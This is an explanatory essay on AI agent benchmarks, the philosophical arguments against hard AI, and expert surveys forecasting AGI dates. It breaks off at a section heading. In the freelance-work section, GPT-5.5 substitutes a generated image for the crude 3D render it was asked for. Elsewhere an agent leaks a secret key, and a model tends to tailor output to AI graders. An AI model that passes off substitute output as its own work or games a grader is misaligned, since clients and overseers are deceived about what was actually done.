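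*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 computer tasks, the median of which takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old-fashioned company website. It must follow the instructions in a PDF, find the right amounts in a messy set of receipts, match them to bank records and look up missing employee details in an earlier report. Halfway through, a new email changes what the claim should include. One of the records is also inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

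Claude Opus 4.8, the best system at launch in June 2026, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it had scored 83.5% on an updated version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks took people about two minutes. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. With partial credit, the two scored 54.8% and 49.5%. Such a gap is expected when tasks have many parts. These tasks have about 27 checkpoints each, and an agent that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only a quarter of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which reports results on a different set of long professional tasks, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with an average score of 77.4%, but with only 45.9% of tasks passed.

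The models also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, while none of the models compared by length completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Giving GPT-5.5 more steps didn't help, since it completed about 14% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500.

The agents could generally click the right buttons and write working code. They failed because they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. They devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from and repairing mistakes. One agent published a software project but included a file containing a secret access key.

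If each mistake were fatal and independent of the others, a system could fail most tasks while rarely making a mistake at any given step. Opus 4.7, when limited to one action per step, took an average of 318 steps and completed 13.9% of the tasks. By the formula, it would have succeeded at about 99.4% of steps, and raising that to 99.8% would be enough to complete about half the tasks. These figures are rough, because real mistakes come in clusters and some tasks are much harder than others, but they suggest that completion rates could rise suddenly after a modest improvement in reliability.

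That may already have happened by September, but AGI Society does not specify whether Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 measures full completion or partial credit. If it measures full completion, the best result more than tripled in three months. If it measures partial credit, the improvement is much smaller, from 54.8%.

### Knowing that the work is bad

Unlike an expense claim, a research question often has no correct answer, and the researcher has to decide which experiments would settle it and whether the answer is any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents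 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credit for computing, and access to the open web. The human authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing software, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People had to fix only one technical fault for them, a bug in the harness. In a survey beforehand, nine of eleven of the researchers' colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

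But the human authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal was available inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

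The agents also received plenty of criticism from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human authors later complained about. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the study. Besides noticing an error, an agent has to judge whether it is fatal or cosmetic, and then throw away several days of work if necessary.

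Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. They have not yet tested the stronger models released since.

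Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. A system called Zochi had one accepted at ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, although people helped to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues don't find this very informative, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

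### Half a million lines of code

The clearest evidence that today's systems can complete long tasks comes from software. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, described using AI to move 535,496 lines of its code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could read carefully. Even one uncaught mistake per 100,000 lines would leave about five in the finished program.

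This is Sumner's own account, but it is consistent with the failed research papers, where the agents also managed all the engineering. Moving a program to a new language is an unusually well-defined job because the old version already does what the new one should do. Nobody has to decide what the software is for, and programmers can check the new version by running both on the same input and comparing the results.

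Anthropic's best example from November had a looser brief. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, more than 1,000 agents spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing a prototype operating system with Fable 5.2. Anthropic says it starts up and works. That is an impressive amount of sustained work, but checking whether an operating system starts is much easier than judging whether a research question was worth asking.

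A technically capable model can also misunderstand its instructions. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also reports that it tends to produce work that an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not that was the aim. This is one reviewer's judgement, but he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

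### Work that a client would pay for

For about a year, AI agents did badly on freelance commissions, as we would expect if they could manage only work that can be checked exactly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly through Upwork, including animations, floor plans, logos and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the original brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

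The early failures were often basic. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%, including videos that stopped too soon. In some architectural projects, a house's design changed from one view to the next.

By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase came from better harnesses and larger budgets. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that agents overrated their own work, so the testers added a second agent to inspect it as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the second approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results, as expected from the error arithmetic.

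However, a critic can only correct errors it can detect. When the testers built an automated judge to replace their human evaluators, it estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9% of the projects, while the humans put the figure at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of its 3D model. The model was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. To catch this, a judge would have to open the 3D file and inspect it, but operating that kind of software is among agents' weakest skills.

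Claude Fable 5.2 leads the 10 November leaderboard at 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 is second at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third at 20.8%, so the most recent jump depends on a single model. Even so, it is strong evidence that AI can handle some new problems that have no built-in check, such as designing a logo, where no program can certify that the client will like the result.

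Surprisingly, the models tested in July succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken a professional longer, whereas on OSWorld 2.0 success rates fell to zero as tasks got longer. The time a person needs is evidently a poor guide to how many chances a model has to make a mistake. A model can finish in minutes a piece of digital art that would take a person hours, but the July models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

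Projects with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side, are still among the hardest. Welingelichte Kringen notes that the index leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and commissions that last for months. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, let alone of all jobs.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes giving the model a kind of project the index excludes. He asked it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce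 the first issues. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. It will take a year of selling to find out whether the business was a good idea.

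## Could hard AI be impossible?

AI agents got much better at freelance work within about a year, so the things they can't do today are a poor guide to what they will never do. Anyone who thinks hard AI will never exist needs an argument for a limit that further progress can't remove. The arguments that philosophers and scientists have offered support three different claims:

- **No machine can do it.** Human thought depends on something that no physical device could reproduce.
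- **No digital computer can do it.** Some other kind of machine might, and the brain may be one.
- **No feasible amount of computing can do it.** A suitable program could exist, but finding it or running it would take more time, data or energy than anyone will ever have.

Each claim implies the ones below it, so the first is the hardest to defend. Its simplest version is that thinking requires an immortal soul. Turing answered this in 1950 by saying that an all-powerful God could give a machine a soul. Few current sceptics rely on the soul argument. Searle's Chinese Room doesn't support any of the three claims, because it concerns whether a machine would understand what it was doing, and Searle thought the brain was itself a machine.

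In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted the best-known arguments against language models in a similar way. He found that a surprising number are about learning. Their proponents can accept that a fast program for producing human-level language exists and still claim that no model could learn it from a realistic amount of data.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any such system that covers basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself leaves some truths about numbers unproved. For a system F, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F never contradicts itself, it can't prove G, so G is true.

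The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In outline:

1. A computer that produces mathematical truths by fixed rules is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
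4. The mathematician can therefore do something the computer can't. The same goes for every other computer, so no computer is equivalent to a human mind.

The weak point is step 3. Gödel showed only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can usually prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. A mathematician could plausibly know this about a short list of axioms, but the F in this argument would have to capture everything the mathematician can do. It would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it contained a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960.

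We also don't know that people are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be obvious laws of logic. In 1902, when his second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the laws led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they withdraw a contradiction once they notice it. But a computer program can do that too. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, so it doesn't limit a machine that makes mistakes and corrects some of them. For example, the Lean kernel that checked the Riemann proof is a formal system with truths it can't prove, but Claude, which suggested many of the proof's arguments, makes mistakes and isn't limited to what Lean can derive.

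Penrose's argument applies only to digital computers, so it doesn't show that hard AI is impossible. He believes that the brain is physical and that mathematical insight is not computable, so he infers that some physical process in the brain can't be computed. He looked for it in a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity, and later, with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Nobody has found such a process, and the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states of this kind would break down in a warm brain much too quickly to affect thought. Even if Penrose is right, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physics.

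### Skill without rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on everyday skill instead of mathematics. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that AI programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts, and that such programs would never match skilled people, who mostly don't work that way. A learner driver follows rules such as keeping two seconds behind the car in front. An experienced driver just sees that the gap is too small. Writing down what she sees would take rules for ice, cyclists and funeral processions, and more rules for deciding which of those applies.

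A related difficulty, the frame problem, is working out what a new fact changes and what it doesn't. If someone moves a cup, its contents move with it but the colour of the wall stays the same, and a program that checked every belief it had would never finish. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this might make human-level thought impossible for a computer. As Guerzhoy notes, the frame problem is intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. People rely on good guesses, and a machine could do the same.

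Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, but his first premise doesn't describe a neural network. Nobody has written rules for when a sentence sounds rude. A language model learns this from examples, much as Dreyfus said people acquire skills. The network does run on exact arithmetic, but neurons also obey exact physical laws, and Dreyfus never thought this meant that a driver was consulting rules.

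Dreyfus recognised that learning systems had changed his case. In the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he argued that any set of examples can be generalised in many ways, and that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared much with them, including their needs and something like their bodies. There is some evidence for this. The network that predicted orbits without learning gravity generalised in a way no physicist would, and the skin-cancer detector that relied on rulers made a similar mistake. But Claude Fable 5.2 has no body, and human evaluators still accepted its work on two-fifths of the freelance projects, so it must have learned a lot about what people consider relevant. Dreyfus's argument still gives good reason to expect strange mistakes from AI, but it doesn't show that hard AI is impossible.

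### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defend "never" in its strongest form in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument and criticises it. He is a computer scientist at Smith's own university, in Buffalo, New York. The main steps are:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system".
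2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system accurately enough.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

They call a system complex if, among other things, its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two and averaging over that behaviour loses information. Conversation is like this. A remark about a birthday cake may refer to a quarrel from ten years ago, and someone who had heard only the last few sentences would miss the point.

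Rapaport disputes nearly every step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. He uses "emulation" to mean doing something exactly as the original does it, perhaps with the same algorithm, and "simulation" to mean only producing the same results. Most AI researchers would be happy with simulation. There is also no standard brain to emulate, since human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have it either, and says the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do.

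Landgrebe and Smith's fourth step goes further than their evidence. They write that complex systems fail the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves room for types that nobody has invented yet. Thurner and colleagues, whose work on complex systems they cite, describe such systems as "algorithmic" and reject the idea that they are beyond understanding. Rapaport concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics. This is weaker than the claim they set out to prove, that no machine could achieve hard AI, and new mathematics might overturn it.

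Their claims about conversation are the easiest to check. They hold that mastering language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that machines can't master it because no adequate training material exists. The claim about machines was wrong for short conversations between strangers, since GPT-4.5 learned from text and passed for human in five-minute games. It may still be true for conversations in a friendship or a long negotiation, which the games didn't test and where much of what matters goes unsaid.

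They also wrote that nobody can build a model that predicts what will happen in a conversation. That claim has held up well, since no system can predict what a particular person will say next, but machines learned to converse anyway. Rapaport asked in 2023 why an AI would need such predictions when people manage without them, and that now looks like the right question.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

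Only one of the main arguments that hard AI will never be built comes with a recent mathematical proof, which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they think a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they argue that no one could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

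They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real one. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method that exists or ever will. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit K, for which

$$p \ge q + \frac{1}{n^{r}}$$

The symbols mean the following:

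- p is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D, the probability distribution that the examples come from.
- q is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like in that situation.
- n is the greatest length of a situation, in bits.
- r is a fixed number. The margin by which the program has to beat chance can therefore shrink as situations get more complex, but only as fast as 1 divided by a fixed power of n.

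This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 50 of them would be suitable, so that a random guess succeeds 5% of the time. If situations are 1,000 bits long and the margin is 1/n², a program that succeeds 5.0001% of the time is good enough. The engineer needs only a small chance of finding such a program, as long as that chance doesn't shrink too fast either.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the task is still intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

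They prove this by reduction. They show that anyone who could do the engineer's task quickly could also solve another problem, which computer scientists already know to be intractable. This other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right.
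- No program of that size is right more often than

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{c}}}$$

Here c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is ½ and the strings are 10,000 bits long, the second term is less than one in 10³⁰, so in this case every program does practically no better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which of the two is true.

Perfect-vs-Chance is hard, despite the large difference between perfection and coin-tossing, because to confirm that a perfect program exists, you more or less have to find it. Trying every possible program would take too long. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable. Like most results of this kind, the proof depends on assumptions that computer scientists widely believe but haven't proved. The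 best known is P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose that a fast method for the engineer's task exists.
2. Feed it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a situation and each label as the human behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
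4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, the method should find something that beats a coin toss, and otherwise there is nothing to find. These steps would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with high probability. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the fast method can't exist.

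Van Rooij and colleagues named this the Ingenia Theorem and concluded from it that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", impressive in places but wrong in exponentially many situations. They argued that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a quick way to assemble the pieces would also be a quick way to do the whole task. They also rejected the claim that AGI is inevitable, since nobody can promise to find something without a workable method for finding it. That argument is sound with or without the theorem.

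### Does the theorem apply to people?

The reduction depends on its second step, where the learning method receives data that have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". The step works only if the method has to handle any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean the distribution of human behaviour when they explain the problem, but an arbitrary distribution in the proof. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and fail on the artificial data without contradicting the theorem. If the method must handle every distribution, the theorem shows only that some things are too hard to learn, which computer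 scientists have known since the 1980s.

To show that the proof contains an error, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to recognise those pictures, which neural networks have been doing since 2012. It would equally rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

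Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. Guerzhoy contrasts this with cryptographic hash functions, which scramble an input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output. Their outputs are easy to generate but practically impossible to learn from, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains much data of this kind.

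Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave the engineer such favourable conditions. This doesn't follow, because perfect data made her task easier but allowing any distribution made it harder, and they haven't shown that the first effect outweighs the second.

A defender of the theorem could say that people with pen and paper can carry out any computation, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues think people can do this in principle, but Guerzhoy doubts that people really carry out arbitrary algorithms. He adds that the task might become much easier if the data included the working on paper, and could become unfair if the data left it out. For example, someone might encrypt a message with a secret list of random numbers. Without the list, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict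 the result, so this failure wouldn't make the machine less intelligent than we are.

He also points out that real learning methods come with inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. A method with the right biases for human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would fail. Nobody has proved or disproved that a machine could have such biases. Children evidently have something like them, given how little language they hear before they can talk.

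The authors have given only a partial answer. Guerzhoy reports that Iris van Rooij, the first author, considers it important that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour meets that condition if thought is an efficient computation, but so do countless other distributions, including the hash functions, so the restriction doesn't fix the proof. In a later article on AI and psychology, van Rooij and Guest again call AI systems decoys and say that they cannot scale, but they don't repair the step that leads to this conclusion. Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

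The success of language models is also difficult to reconcile with the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues set a very low standard and say that existing systems fail to meet even that. Yet a language model that chooses among 50,000 possible next words picks the one a person wrote far more often than once in 50,000 tries. The researchers expect such successes to disappear under stricter tests, and the kiwi problems show that this can happen. But a system can make many mistakes and still do much better than chance.

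They could fairly reply that the theorem is about how difficulty grows, so success at one level of complexity can't refute it. But then the theorem doesn't support their conclusion about the next few decades, because it doesn't establish where the difficulty becomes overwhelming. That might happen only in situations more complex than any that people face.

### The argument from the brain

The main argument that hard AI is possible is that human brains already do what hard AI would have to do, and brains are physical systems. If a computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as necessary, it could do the same.

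The first part is strong evidence against the claim that no machine can think. Anyone who rejects it has to hold that the mind isn't physical or that the brain isn't a machine. Landgrebe and Smith take the second view, saying that people are not machines "of any kind", but as Rapaport observes, that depends on what counts as a machine. The definition doesn't determine whether someone could build something that works on the same principles as the brain.

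The second part is less secure because it assumes that a computer can simulate everything relevant in the brain, which Penrose denies. The assumption is reasonable, since no known process in the brain is beyond computation, but it hasn't been proven.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. Cognitive scientists generally assume that people can only have mental abilities that work within limited time and resources, an idea that *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis. If this is right, thinking like a person doesn't inherently require astronomical resources. Doing it on a digital computer could still take a great deal of computation. No existing machine could come close to simulating every molecule in a brain, and nobody knows how much of that detail could be left out. An AI that did the same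 jobs in its own way might not need to simulate a brain at all.

Van Rooij and colleagues could accept all of this, because their theorem is about finding the program, not running it. But evolution has already produced human brains. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human language were truly intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in that much luck. Luck is harder to dismiss than he suggests, though, because only planets where such creatures evolved would have anyone to ask the question. A simpler possibility is that the task was never intractable.

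A tractable problem can still take enormous time and resources to solve. Evolution needed billions of years and a whole planet of living things to produce the human brain. Engineers have a big advantage over evolution because they can train their systems on what people have already written and done. No one knows how much of the search this saves, and it can't be inferred from the fact that brains exist.

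It also doesn't indicate when hard AI might arrive. Birds had been flying for over 100 million years before the Wright brothers took off in 1903. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release vast amounts of energy, but physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s and there is still no commercial one. Someone convinced that hard AI is possible could expect it in two years, in two hundred, or never, if they think that people will ban it, run out of money for it or destroy themselves first.

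## What dates do experts and forecasters give?

Dates for hard AI usually come from asking people who work on AI or people with a good record of forecasting. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers and arrived at 2042. That is the year in which the average of many people's probabilities reaches 50%, though news reports often present such a figure as the year when experts expect human-level AI. A very similar question in the same survey produced 2098.

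### How a survey produces a year

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions each time. The main one is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their paper on the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues define this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also told them to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them, and to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

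According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI in the first survey was meant to capture what people mean by "human-level" or "general" AI, as opposed to narrow AI. It is therefore close to hard AI in the range sense, and how the machines do the work doesn't matter. Because HLMI covers plumbing and surgery as well as office work, it is harder to reach than AGI under most definitions. It is easier in one respect, because the definition refers to machines in the plural. Ten thousand specialised programs and robots that together covered every task would count as HLMI, even if each was soft AI.

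According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researchers randomly assign each respondent one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents say how many years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

Three numbers leave a lot of years unaccounted for, so the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, which gives the probability that HLMI will exist within *t* years as

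$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\, dx$$

Here *k* controls the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1, or 100%. A computer adjusts *k* and θ until the curve passes as close as possible to the three answers.

Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 70. A curve with *k* = 2 and θ = 18 gives 11%, 50% and 90%. It also gives about 77% within 50 years, which she wasn't asked about.

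AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one person's curve gives an 80% chance of HLMI by 2050 and another's gives 20%, their joint date is 2050, even though one of them thinks HLMI will probably exist by then and the other thinks it probably won't.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) combines the curves differently. It uses the median *k* and the median θ of all its respondents, which reduces the influence of people with extreme views. Applied to the 2016 answers, this method gives 2058, whereas AI Impacts got 2061. The choice of average therefore makes little difference to the 50% year, though it matters more for dates far in the future.

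### The dates from 1973 to 2024

According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of the researchers in a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973 thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The sample was unusual, though. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, and that 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it is possible, and the AGI groups did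 give the earliest dates.

AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to every author it can find from leading AI conferences and journals. It offers payment and keeps the invitation vague so that it doesn't hear only from people with strong views about the subject. In 2016 it received 352 responses from authors at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the 50% year for HLMI was 2061.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. They set a slightly lower bar, asking when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 289 researchers who answered gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original question with people from the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of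 that size could be chance in such a small group.

The date from AI Impacts' surveys barely changed between 2016 and 2022, when it was 2060 (some later accounts give 2059). In the October 2023 survey it dropped to 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys probably explains much of the change, but AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, so some of the difference could be due to who answered. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those invited, and 1,714 of them answered the question about HLMI.

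The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The analysis covers 1,580 of those replies, because the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. That was 18 years away, down from 45 years in the survey taken eight years earlier.

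The 2042 figure was already out of date when it appeared. Respondents answered more than a year before the first ARC-AGI-3 scores and almost two years before the Riemann proof, so the survey can't capture any effect those results had on their expectations. It also probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for respondents.

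### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks some respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% year for this was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. In the 2024 survey it was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI.

These answers are hard to reconcile. Every job consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, operates and explains the risks to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. It could come earlier, because HLMI also includes tasks that aren't part of any occupation.

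*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggests that full automation also requires economic deployment. The report, which language models mostly drafted, is mistaken on this point. The question is about when machines *could* do every job, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't affect the answer.

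When AI Impacts announced the results of the 2023 survey, it said the two questions had got very different answers "as always". Nobody involved in the survey claims to know the full explanation. The two dates come from different, randomly assigned groups, so individual researchers were not necessarily contradicting themselves, although the blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

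The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents consider particular ones, including AI researcher, and think of one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a nursery teacher or a judge may give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". If so, the HLMI date may be too early because respondents didn't think about the hardest tasks, or the occupations date may be too late because they focused too much on them.

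The curve-fitting probably adds to the gap. In 2023 the answers to the two questions were only ten years apart at the 10% level, with 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation. The 69-year gap appears at the 50% level, where the date for full automation is 2116. That is decades later than any date in the fixed-years version of the questions, so for people who got that version, the researchers had to extend the curve far past the last answer.

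The gap was even larger in 2022, when the date for full automation was 2164, more than a century after the date for HLMI. Both dates have since moved earlier.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The choice between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions affects the forecasts. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people asked to name years gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked to name probabilities. At that rate, if the group naming probabilities put the 50% year 50 years away, the group naming years would put it about 22 years away. AI Impacts found the same tendency in 2016.

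When Zhang and colleagues included both the wording of the question and respondents' backgrounds in their analysis, only the wording clearly predicted the dates. In an analysis that left out the wording, researchers who had done their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had done theirs in North America.

The two versions may get different answers because a person naming the year when HLMI will be 90% likely must first imagine that it will almost certainly exist, while a person giving a probability for ten years from now can simply write a small number. The researchers don't know which version better reflects what people believe, and many respondents may not have had a settled belief before they opened the questionnaire.

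Combining the two versions hides this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues estimate that changes of wording can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is more than the five-year fall from 2047 to 2042. AI Impacts used the same wording both times, so the fall may be real, but another reasonable questionnaire could easily have produced a date a decade earlier or later. AI Impacts accepts that these are rough estimates.

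### Why a median of 2050 can mean a 40% chance

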